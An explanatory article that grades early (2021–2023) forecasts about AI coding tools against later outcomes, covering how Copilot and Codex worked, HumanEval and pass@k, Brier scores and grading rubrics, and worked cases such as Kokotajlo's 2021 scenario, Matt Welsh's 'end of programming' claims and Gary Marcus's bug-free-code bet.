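# Early predictions about AI coding tools, scored against what happened

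## The coding tools of 2021 to 2023 and who made forecasts about them

AI coding tools are programs that write source code for a human programmer. The first to reach a wide public was GitHub Copilot. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, opened it to a limited number of testers in June 2021. Between 2021 and 2023, executives, researchers, economists, lawyers and working programmers publicly predicted how good the code would get, how many people would use the tools, what would happen to programmers' jobs and whether the courts would step in. As of December 2026, there is evidence to check many of these early forecasts. Judging them fairly requires some knowledge of the tools available at the time, because the tools of 2021 did much less than the ones programmers use now.

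### How code completion worked

A code model is a language model trained on source code. A language model repeatedly predicts the next small piece of text, so it can continue the first half of a function (a named, reusable block of code) with a likely second half. OpenAI built Codex, the code model behind Copilot, by training a GPT model further on public code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues report in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that OpenAI collected Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, removed those that looked machine-generated or oddly formatted, and trained on the remaining 159 gigabytes. The largest Codex model had 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

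Copilot put the model inside the editor, the program in which a programmer writes code. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 people work with it and described their sessions. Whenever the programmer stops typing for about a second, grey text appears at the cursor with the model's suggestion for the rest of the line or the next several lines. Pressing tab accepts the suggestion, and continuing to type dismisses it. In one scenario based on these sessions, a man solving a puzzle has to read rules of the form "AB => C" from a file. He writes a comment describing the format and begins the function. When he gets to the line that must split a rule in two, Copilot suggests the correct command for splitting text at the arrow, and he accepts it in a fraction of a second.

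The comment helped because it was part of the text the model was continuing. Programmers soon learned to steer Copilot this way. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) gives a typical example, the comment "split the data into train and test sets". If the first suggestion was poor, programmers could bring up others with a keyboard shortcut.

Barke and colleagues saw people use Copilot in two different ways. Some knew what they wanted to write and used it to write faster. Others were unsure how to proceed, perhaps because they had never used a particular library, so they read several suggestions to find a starting point, then ran the code to see whether it worked. Two people could therefore try Copilot in the same week and form different ideas of what it was for, which may be one reason their predictions disagree.

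Very little of a programmer's project reached the model. GitHub (2023) explained that the first version of Copilot drew only on the file the programmer was working in, and that at first the model received only the code before the cursor. Even in May 2023, models fast enough to keep up with someone typing could take in only about 6,000 characters, or roughly 150 lines. Programmers accepted 5% more suggestions, in relative terms, when GitHub added similar snippets from other open files, and another 10% when it added the code after the cursor.

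Copilot also did not run or test the code it wrote, so programmers had to find the mistakes themselves. *Taking Flight with Copilot*, a set of early studies by Bird, Ford and colleagues at Microsoft and GitHub, observed five professional Python developers using Copilot for the first time and found that they often spent more time reading and reviewing code than writing it. Five people is a tiny sample, but the finding fits the tool's design.

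### What Codex could do in 2021

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a test of 164 problems that gave forecasters a number to work from. Each problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a docstring, a short English description of what the function should do, and the model has to write the rest. The result counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's unit tests, which run the function on an input and compare its output with the right answer. Problems have 7.7 unit tests on average, and some are about as hard as a simple job-interview question. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to published puzzles are easy to find.

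Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model from 2020, solved none, and the largest free model from Tabnine, a code-completion product already on the market, solved 2.6%. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex solved 70.2% at least once. Codex-S, a variant with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with 100.

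The measure is called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts works. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 programs for each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all the problems:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the 200 are all wrong. Three of the paper's sample problems show why extra attempts help. Codex wrote a correct program to add one to every number in a list on 90% of tries. For summing the odd numbers in a list's even positions, it succeeded on 17% of tries, which makes at least one success in a hundred tries almost certain. On a third problem, undoing a simple scrambling of letters, it succeeded once in 200 tries, which still gives about a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred.

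Someone still has to pick out the attempt that works. On HumanEval the unit tests do that, but as Chen and colleagues point out, a programmer in the middle of a line has no tests ready and wants to see one suggestion. When Codex-S chose among its 100 attempts by its own confidence, without the tests, it solved 44.5% of the problems. The relevant range for judging a completion tool was therefore roughly 30% to 45%. Barke and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2022 that Codex solved 30–70% of new Python problems, which combines two different measurements. Copilot ran a separate production version of Codex, so none of these percentages strictly applies to it.

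Codex did badly when a docstring described a long chain of operations, which was a reason to doubt that it would manage whole programs. But its pass rate rose smoothly with model size, so forecasters who expected larger models had grounds to expect better ones. A version 40 times smaller solved 13.2% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. Later models have since solved nearly all of the benchmark.

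### From completion to agents

The date of a prediction matters for scoring because forecasters in the summer of 2021 and the spring of 2023 had experience with different products.

- 29 June 2021: GitHub (2021) launched Copilot as a technical preview with limited places, describing it as a tool for "suggesting whole lines or entire functions". Hundreds of thousands of developers tried the preview.
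- 21 June 2022: Copilot went on sale. GitHub (2022) set the price for individuals at $10 a month or $100 a year, and kept it free for verified students and for maintainers of popular open-source projects.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in ordinary conversation, a date that HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) records. It was a general product, but the first sample exchange in the launch post by OpenAI (2022) begins with a user whose code is not working.
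- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model. Willison (2023), a programmer who keeps a running log of AI news, copied out the company's own summary, in which OpenAI claimed human-level results on various professional and academic tests and conceded that the model was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".
- 24 February 2025: Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, launched Claude Code, as Willison (2025) noted in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*.
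- 19 May 2025: GitHub added an agent to Copilot. According to GitHub (2025), a programmer could assign it an item from the project's to-do list, and it would change the code in the background, run the tests and then ask for a review.

The last two entries are coding agents, which edit files, run tests and work through a whole task with little supervision. Agents came into everyday use in the first half of 2025. Everyone who made an early forecast therefore based it on a completion tool or a chatbot, and had to guess whether something like an agent would follow.

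A forecast made between 2021 and 2023 would have had to be bold to match the coding tools of late 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its strongest public model, describes an agent that works for days on loosely defined engineering problems across several code repositories, tests its own work as it goes, and can direct hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. That is a vendor describing its own product, but outside measurement also suggests that agents can complete long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by how long their tasks would take a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable because METR's current set of tasks cannot support them.

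### Who made the forecasts

The companies selling the tools made the first forecasts. In 2021, the week Copilot launched, GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, answered a question on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, about whether it would displace developers. He called AI the third revolution in programming productivity, after better tools (compilers, debuggers) and open source, and added that "there will always be problems for humans to solve". Vendors had usage data that nobody else could see, but they also had a strong incentive to promise faster programming and to avoid telling customers that the product would replace them.

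Some of the AI researchers worked for vendors. Chen and most of the Codex team were at OpenAI, and their paper includes an appendix on economic effects. Bird and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and GitHub, expected AI tools to be helping with code review, failing tests and broken builds within five years. University researchers such as Barke and her co-authors had no product to sell, though a lab also benefits if the technology it studies turns out to matter. The researchers' advantage over other forecasters was their familiarity with results such as the smooth rise in pass rates with model size.

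Programmers were the largest group, and they were making predictions about their own jobs. Visual Studio Magazine's *Will AI Replace Developers?*, published in the week of the launch, counted 1,225 comments on the Hacker News thread and 532 on Reddit, and reprinted a selection. One commenter thought the tools could start to replace programmers in 20 years. Another expected AI to win almost all coding competitions within a lifetime. A sceptic said that self-driving cars had replaced no drivers some 15 years after the robot-car races that started the excitement, and that the last 10% is the hard part. Commenters also disagreed about demand. Some argued that more productive programmers would be more in demand, and one replied that office software for secretaries had ended with everyone managing their own calendar. The magazine chose these comments, so they don't show how common each view was,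 but they include most of the arguments that economists later made at greater length.

Economists and government statisticians mostly studied whole occupations, and few asked whether a model could write a given function. Economists listed the tasks that make up an occupation and rated how many of them a language model could speed up. This rating, known as AI exposure, does not by itself predict job losses. Government statisticians, such as those at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, publish ten-year projections of employment by occupation. Neither group had much money at stake, and the official projections in particular rely on past trends, so they are slow to reflect a sudden change.

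Lawyers and open-source activists were interested in where the training data came from. Much of the public code on GitHub carries a licence that lets anyone reuse it on conditions, such as crediting the author or releasing their own version on the same terms. Bird and colleagues read all 279 general-feedback and showcase posts in the discussion forum for preview users and found that some users already believed Copilot's suggestions might have to carry open licences, while others asked who would own the copyright in them. The lawyers' and activists' predictions often came from people who meant to bring the outcome about, by suing or by persuading projects to leave GitHub, and a litigant's public confidence is weak evidence of how a court will rule.

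The last group was the users of forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where people assign probabilities to questions that have a closing date and a written rule for deciding the answer. Their stake is mostly their track record. They wrote far less about code models than the other groups, but their forecasts are the easiest to score.

### What a randomized trial adds

For some of these forecasts, especially those about speed, the kind of evidence matters as much as the amount. In early 2022, Bird and colleagues surveyed Copilot preview users about their productivity. They sent 17,420 questionnaires, only to people who had opted in to receive messages, and got 2,047 back, about 12%. People who disliked Copilot had probably stopped using it or ignored the email. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people in a study differ systematically from those left out. The survey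 also recorded how productive people felt, which may differ from how much they got done. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report by Anthropic, gave little weight to a survey of model use for similar reasons, including its sample size, its framing and earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Comparing the actual output of users and non-users avoids relying on self-reports but still leaves a selection effect, because keen or skilled programmers may adopt a new tool sooner and would have been faster without it. A randomized controlled trial (RCT) deals with both problems by choosing at random which programmers or tasks get the tool, then timing the work. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in skill, enthusiasm and task difficulty, and in ways nobody measured, so a gap in finishing times larger than chance would produce must come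 from the tool. The result holds only for the people, tasks and version of the tool in the trial, which is a serious limit when the tools change every few months.

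## How a loosely worded forecast can be scored

A randomized trial of how much faster programmers worked can settle a forecast only if the forecaster committed to something the trial measured, and many forecasters don't. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined old forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, because the forecasters had used vague words and rarely put a number on their confidence, and there was usually no simple baseline for comparison. Most early forecasts about code models look less far ahead but have the same faults.

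### From a sentence to a grade

A grader starts by copying out the claim, the date the forecaster made it, the deadline, any quantity and any stated probability. The grader then chooses a measure, which is the published figure or event that will determine the grade. The grader looks up the outcome only after making that choice, and then assigns a grade.

Some forecasts are easy to score. One of Muehlhauser's examples, from 1972, put the carbon dioxide concentration at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. Another example, a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, is harder to score. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the answer depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Vague wording does no harm if every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict, but here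 different readings lead to different verdicts.

The expressions "could", "up to" and "eventually" are the main reason forecasts about technology are hard to score. An invented example is "AI could eventually make programmers up to 50% faster". A 5% gain fits "up to 50%". If there is no gain at all, "eventually" leaves time for one, and "could" means only that one is possible. Only a gain of more than 50% would contradict the forecast, and the forecaster would have counted that as a success. A fair rule is to give a forecast credit only for what it rules out, and this one rules out almost nothing. Nat Friedman's remark in 2021 that there would always be problems for humans to solve has the same weakness if it is read as a forecast about jobs, because it would still be true if there were a tenth as many programmers.

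There are five possible grades.

- Borne out: the event happened by the deadline, or the outcome fell within the stated range or close to the stated figure.
- Partly borne out: the forecaster got the direction right and the size or date wrong, or got one half of a two-part claim right.
- Wrong: the deadline passed without the event, or something happened that the forecaster had ruled out.
- Not yet due: the deadline falls after December 2026 and the outcome is still open.
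- Too vague to score: reasonable readings of the words lead to different grades.

A forecast for 2030 can come true early, and a claim that AI will never do something is proven wrong as soon as AI does it. But because there is always time left, no one can disprove an undated forecast that AI will "eventually" do something or confirm that it "never" will.

Some graders measure how quickly a pending forecast is coming true. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* for *AI 2027*, the scenario of very rapid AI progress that they had helped to write. They put progress on the measurable items at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a July 2026 update raised that to about 75%. The figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A pace estimate is worth reporting,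 but it can't replace a grade, because progress may later speed up or stall.

*Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, and rates two of the essay's eight major predictions as too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the test later.

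### The Brier score, and why a rubric usually has to do

If the forecaster gave a probability, the grader can be exact. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For N forecasts the grader takes the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i and oᵢ is its outcome. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25.

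Suppose Ann gives three events probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first happens. Her scores are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.18. Ben leans the same way on each event but with certainty, answering 100%, 100% and 0%. His scores are 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.33. Both leaned the right way on two of the three events, but Ben's average is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by answering 50% each time.

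The squaring also rewards honesty. If Ann believes an event is 70% likely, she should expect a score of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. A forecaster who believes q and states p expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper, and Muehlhauser complains that some forecasting studies used improper ones. Even with a proper rule, he points out, people who forecast sports or the weather may earn better Brier scores than people who forecast new social movements simply because sports and the weather are easier to predict.

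Few early forecasts about code models include a probability. Most that do come from forecasting sites, such as the Manifold market on the Copilot lawsuit. The experts whose forecasts METR collected for its trial of programming speed predicted an amount, which a grader can compare directly with the result. The rest are mostly sentences from blog posts, interviews and comment threads. In *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues proposed inferring the missing probability from the wording. However, readers take "likely" to mean very different probabilities, and Muehlhauser wants more validation before relying on the method.

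Loosely worded forecasts are usually scored with a rubric. In 2022 Arb Research graded hundreds of old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Its graders marked each one as right, wrong or ambiguous and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Spicer argues in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that an objective measure such as the Brier score is inappropriate for predictions like these, but that subjective scores can still be informative. He then had a language model grade some of Asimov's predictions with almost the same rubric. The model and Arb gave identical scores to seven of ten predictions that both had found.

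That is a small test, but three disagreements in ten is about what one might expect from loose wording. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel was much less than fifty years away. Sputnik flew eight years later, but Arb marked the prediction wrong, apparently because the grader took him to mean mass travel. A grade on this kind of claim is of little use unless the evidence appears next to it, so that readers can disagree.

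A forecaster can also get a high hit rate just by choosing easy questions. In *Futurist predictions*, a review of well-known forecasters, Luu (2022) gave the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, and explained that Caplan mostly took the other side of other people's bad bets and made very conservative predictions.

### How hindsight gets into the scoring

People mostly remember forecasts that came true or failed spectacularly, so scoring only those shows little about how well people forecast. Luu found that poor predictors often pick out a few predictions that were accurate, or that vaguely resemble something accurate, and use them to sell their next ones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy, and an admirer supported the figure with a list of 147 predictions. Luu checked the same list and got 7%.

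The remedy is to choose the forecasters before knowing how they did. Karnofsky, who commissioned Arb's work, says in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he picked the three novelists because they were famous for their fiction. Arb left the fiction out and graded only essays, books and interviews. Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. On the predictions Arb rated as difficult, Heinlein got one right and sixteen wrong. Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, also to avoid choosing forecasters by their results. They all had poor records, so he added better forecasters from memory for comparison, and he admits that this second group may be biased.

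For predictions about code models, the best protection against selecting in hindsight is a collection that someone made at the time. Visual Studio Magazine chose its Copilot comments in the week of the launch, so although its editors had their own taste, they couldn't have picked comments because they turned out to be right.

Hindsight can also affect the choice of measure. Once people know an outcome, it seems to have been obvious, and they tend to read a loose forecast as if it had described that outcome. A forecast of "more productive programmers" could refer to time per task, lines of code or finished products, and a sympathetic grader can usually find one that went up. Different measures can also lead to opposite verdicts on the same forecasters. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, published an analysis of AI forecasts from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. The forecasters had underestimated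 progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, in publication counts and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators, so a grader could call them too cautious or too excited depending on the measure.

Before checking the result, the grader should choose a measure based on the forecaster's own words or the data the forecaster was looking at. If two measures are equally reasonable and give different answers, the grader should record both.

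### Six kinds of reasoning

A grade says whether a forecast was right. To learn anything for the next forecast, it helps to know how the forecaster got there. Luu noted for each person what the predictions relied on, and found that people with deep knowledge of a subject did better than people who applied one big idea to everything. Early forecasts about code models mostly rest on one or more of these:

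- Extending a trend. Codex's pass rate rose smoothly with model size, so a forecaster could extend the line. This can fail when someone bends the data to suit the line. In 2001 Kurzweil put the gain in life expectancy at almost half a year per year and expected it to pass a full year within a decade, although Luu gives the actual gain as about 0.3 worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.
- Judging from the tool's present faults. Copilot couldn't run its own code in 2021, and it was tempting to conclude that programmers would always have to. That holds only if the fault is hard to fix.
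- Inferring from a task to a whole job. If a model can write functions, and programmers write functions, then perhaps it can replace programmers. The weak point is everything else that programmers do.
- Analogy with earlier programming tools. Compilers made programmers faster and the profession grew, so AI might do the same. The sceptic in 2021 who brought up self-driving cars was also using an analogy, but with a different technology and a gloomier result.
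- Legal argument. The forecaster reads a statute or a licence and predicts what a court will decide.
- Claims by interested parties. This describes the speaker's position and not the logic, so it normally accompanies another tag. Friedman's remarks at the Copilot launch were an analogy, and he was also selling the product.

The tag and the grade have to stay separate, because people can be right for bad reasons. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu notes that someone could have sensible reasons and a dismal record, while someone else could be correct every time with reasons that are all wrong. Luu begins the review by listing his own investments and past positions on AI, which more graders should do.

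### A worked case: "What 2026 looks like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of AI from 2022 to 2026. He is a former researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk and later became the lead author of *AI 2027*. He gave dates but few quantities and no probabilities, and he expected reality to diverge from the story quickly. He also challenged anyone criticizing the story in hindsight to produce their own scenario, written in 2021, that was as detailed and more accurate.

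*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, split the story into separate claims and graded the ones about 2022 to 2024 with Arb's rubric.

| Year | Claims graded | Right | Wrong | Partly right or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| All | 35 | 19 | 7 | 9 |

The post's total row has 6 wrong and 8 partly right, which doesn't add up to 35. The share of predictions that were fully right fell from 78% to 50% to 44% as the story moved further from 2021. The grader thought the technical claims had generally done better than the ones about society, and that the story was a little too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

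Over half right is a strong result for a story that its author didn't offer as a set of predictions. But the LessWrong grader spent only about an hour on it, relying mostly on intuition, and several of the verdicts could easily have been different. One of the 35 claims, that in 2022 "the hype is building", is too vague to score under the five grades above. Kokotajlo had also written that nobody would train anything substantially bigger in 2024 than the year before. The grader listed this among the most impressive hits. The next year, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and described the same claim as a miss, because companies had trained some bigger models. Kokotajlo agreed. The grader also marked as wrong the claim that the hype would begin to fade in 2024, but a commenter replied that it was completely right. The claims also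 depend on one another, since a story that gets the pace of progress right will get many details right at once, so they amount to far fewer than 35 independent tests.

In his 2026 interview with Collier, Kokotajlo was fairly critical of his predictions about society. He had expected AI propaganda to split the internet into rival ideological camps and thinks he was probably wrong. He said he overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories, but that his predictions there were "insufficiently quantitative" to judge properly. He believes he correctly predicted the move from text predictors to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, then to agents, and roughly when each would happen. He described his method as working out the obvious next step, and said he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

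The 2021 essay mentions programming only in passing, as a "web dev" skill, but its forecast about agents bears directly on coding tools. The forecast, dated August 2021, is that by 2025 good AI agents will use computers, browse the web, run on their own for long periods and talk to people. It gives no quantity or probability. The natural measure is whether such products were in use by the end of 2025. Claude Code and GitHub's agent both appeared in the first half of that year, so the forecast came true.

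Kokotajlo's explanation was wrong. He expected companies to get agents by training language models to play games, probably Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. In the interview with Collier, he called this "totally wrong". The companies instead built training environments out of mathematics problems, coding problems and web research, and rewarded the models for succeeding in them. The forecast is scored "partly borne out" and tagged "extending a trend". Someone who believed the whole forecast in 2021 would have expected agents, but would have had little reason to expect programming to be one of the main things companies trained them on.

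Kokotajlo's skill as a forecaster is harder to judge. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right", then lists exceptions, including US chip export controls, which came in 2022 instead of 2024 as he had predicted. The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, is a co-author of *AI 2027*, so the praise comes from an interested party. When Thane (2025), a commenter on LessWrong, asked how wild the 2021 story had seemed when it was written, Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had found it about right. If so, an outside grader will overrate how hard it was to predict. The essay is also famous because it did well, so without other scenarios from 2021 graded in the same way, it is hard to separate his skill from luck.

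### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

Forecasts are much easier to score when they contain numbers, as Todd (2026) shows in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public, himself and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). Much of the material comes from a forecasting panel that he joined in August 2025. Its members answered the same questions with the same deadlines, so he could compare their forecasts directly.

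| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
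| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He traces his own errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread benchmark trends. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%.

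The claim that almost everyone was too slow needs some qualification. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in a different survey were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where progress beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. Todd's conclusion also depends partly on the measure, as in the Metaculus tournament. He agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and by his account it hasn't. His own revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion across the leading companies, may turn out too high. The forecasts he scored were also made when agents already existed or were about to. People forecasting in 2021 had only a completion tool and were often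 talking about jobs, so his verdict doesn't automatically apply to them.

His finding about company leaders is useful for judging vendors' claims. He writes that listeners would have done pretty well if they had assumed that anything a chief executive promised within six months would take six to 18 months. Over those 18 months, the people with the most to gain from exaggeration were closer to the truth than the superforecasters. That is a reason to record who made a claim and then grade it by the same standard as any other.

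## Forecasts of what the tools would be able to write

In 2021, Codex's trouble with long chains of operations was evidence about whether a code model would ever write a whole program. Chen and colleagues found that each extra operation in a docstring cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate, five extra operations make success 32 to 243 times less likely. One docstring asked for a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of all four numbers. Codex's function left w unchanged and did not return the product.

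Writing a real program takes thousands of steps. If errors kept compounding from step to step, the tools would be useful for little beyond short functions, but if larger models or some new method prevented this, they could write whole applications. Most early forecasts about capability depend on which outcome the forecaster expected, although few forecasters said so.

### Forecasts that the tools would do much more

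In 2022, Bird and colleagues made a five-year forecast that covered code review, failing tests and broken builds. They thought the tools might also write tests, draft documentation and refactor large codebases (reorganize the code without changing what it does), and concluded that AI could probably help with any task that involves reasoning about code. They expected programmers to spend more time judging proposed bug fixes and less time fixing bugs.

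In January 2023, Matt Welsh, a former Harvard computer science professor who had also led engineering teams at Google, published an essay called "The End of Programming" in *Communications of the ACM*. *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, a later article in the same magazine, says Welsh compared programmers to dinosaurs waiting for the meteor. He expected most software to be written by AI systems that are trained rather than programmed.

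The essay contains almost no dates, and the dates Welsh gave over the next few months are inconsistent. In *Interview with Matt Welsh* (Farrow and Welsh, 2023), from that same January, he said his argument assumed about a decade of progress and that anything possible in the next couple of years would be "far more limited". The New Stack's *Coding Sucks Anyway* (2023) quotes him telling more than 200 computer scientists in February that he saw no reason why Copilot "in a year or two, or maybe three" wouldn't write the rest of a file after a programmer had typed a few lines at the top. The article's subheading changed this to the end of programming within three years, a much bigger claim than the one he had dated. A May slide in *Large language models and the end of programming* (Welsh, 2023) lists "Slide rule 1859-1975" and below it "Computer science 1959-2030".

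He argued that Copilot was limited only by data and computing power, and that both were abundant. He was also running Fixie, a startup that sold a platform for building software out of language models, and the slides include a pitch for it.

The May slides also compare costs. In them, a software engineer costs $312,000 a year in pay and benefits, or $1,200 per working day, and checks in about 100 lines of code a day. At ten tokens per line (a token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes) and $0.02 per thousand tokens, Welsh put a day's worth of code from GPT-3 at 12 cents, but his figures give 2 cents. More importantly, he priced the engineer's day as if it consisted only of typing 100 lines, leaving out the reading of existing code, testing and retrying that agents turned out to need.

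Academic AI researchers expected slower progress than Welsh did, but still expected a lot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. One question asked when AI would be able to build a payment processing site from scratch. About 250 people answered each question of this kind, each giving three pairs of years and probabilities. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave at least a 50% chance that the task would be feasible by 2028, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

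The same survey asked which occupation would be among the last AI could fully automate. Computer and mathematical work was the most common category among the written answers. The respondents evidently thought a programmer's job involved more than building a whole website.

The most aggressive forecasts came from social media. In *The Post-Developer Era*, web developer Comeau (2025) recalls that when OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 in March 2023, people generally expected machines to write all software soon, and the common view on Twitter was that human developers had only a few months left. Comeau argued at the time that the models would assist developers rather than replace them.

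### Forecasts that the tools would fall short

*GitHub CoPilot isn’t changing the future* (2021), a column dated 21 July, took the opposite view three weeks after the Copilot preview opened. It responded to analysts at the research firm Forrester, who had predicted that "TuringBots", their name for software that helps build software, would let companies build and change applications "orders of magnitude faster". The columnist accepted that such tools might change how companies write software, but told readers not to expect it "anytime soon", because the industry had been promising for decades to make programming unnecessary. The columnist also noted that James Gosling, who designed the Java language, had declared in 2006 that the mobile phone was tomorrow's desktop, yet manufacturers had just shipped 71.6 million desktops and laptops in a single quarter.

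Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, made the most precise sceptical forecast. At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and listed five things he predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029. The fourth was to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a plain-language specification or by talking with a non-expert user. Combining existing libraries didn't count. Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five.

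Marcus's reason was the long tail of unusual situations. He argued that existing techniques did well on common cases, because there was plenty of data about them, and badly on rare ones, where people fall back on reasoning. He thought deep learning would need other tools alongside it, and that seven years might not be enough to invent them and get them working.

Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) repeated the test in *Fortune* on 3 June, after Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, had matched the stake. The pool soon reached $500,000, but Musk had still not answered a week after the letter. Marcus reused the sentence about 10,000 lines in the terms of a later bet. Such consistency is unusual and makes the prediction easier to grade.

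The requirement that the code be "bug-free" makes the test difficult. If faults occur at random in one line per 1,000, the chance that 10,000 lines contain none is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A 90% chance of a bug-free program would require a fault rate of about one line in 95,000. Few human programmers could meet that standard, so an AI could be better than nearly all of them and still fail the test.

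Manifold's prediction market *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* treats Marcus's original wording as untestable and instead accepts a program of 10,000 lines if it has no more bugs than a human's version would. The AI may use libraries as often as human programmers do, and it has to manage only typical projects, so highly secure code and optimizing compilers are exempt. Traders have put the chance at 80%, but an AI could meet this looser standard even if Marcus is right about his original claim.

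### What the benchmark scores measure

HumanEval can't settle any of these forecasts because its tasks are short functions. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton released in October 2023, comes closer. Each task is a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. The AI receives the report or request with the project's code, and has to change the code to resolve it. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's programmers wrote for the real fix. Tests that used to fail must now pass, and those that used to pass must keep passing.

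The best AI result on SWE-bench, a set of coding problems, rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. Few early forecasters expected such fast progress. Researchers answered Grace's survey in the same season that SWE-bench appeared, when AI systems were failing on more than nine in ten of its problems.

A score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified falls well short of showing that AI could do 71.7% of a programmer's work. Human programmers checked the benchmark's 500 tasks and estimated that about nine in ten would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Someone had already found and described each problem. The tests only check behaviour, so a messy fix gets the same credit as a clean one.

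In February 2026 OpenAI said that the SWE-bench Verified benchmark had lost its value (Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. The size of each error is unknown, so nobody can say whether a high score in 2026 is too high or too low. These errors are less likely to explain the early rise of 67 percentage points in a year, which is far larger than a few flawed tests could produce. AI systems were also getting better at long tasks by other measures.

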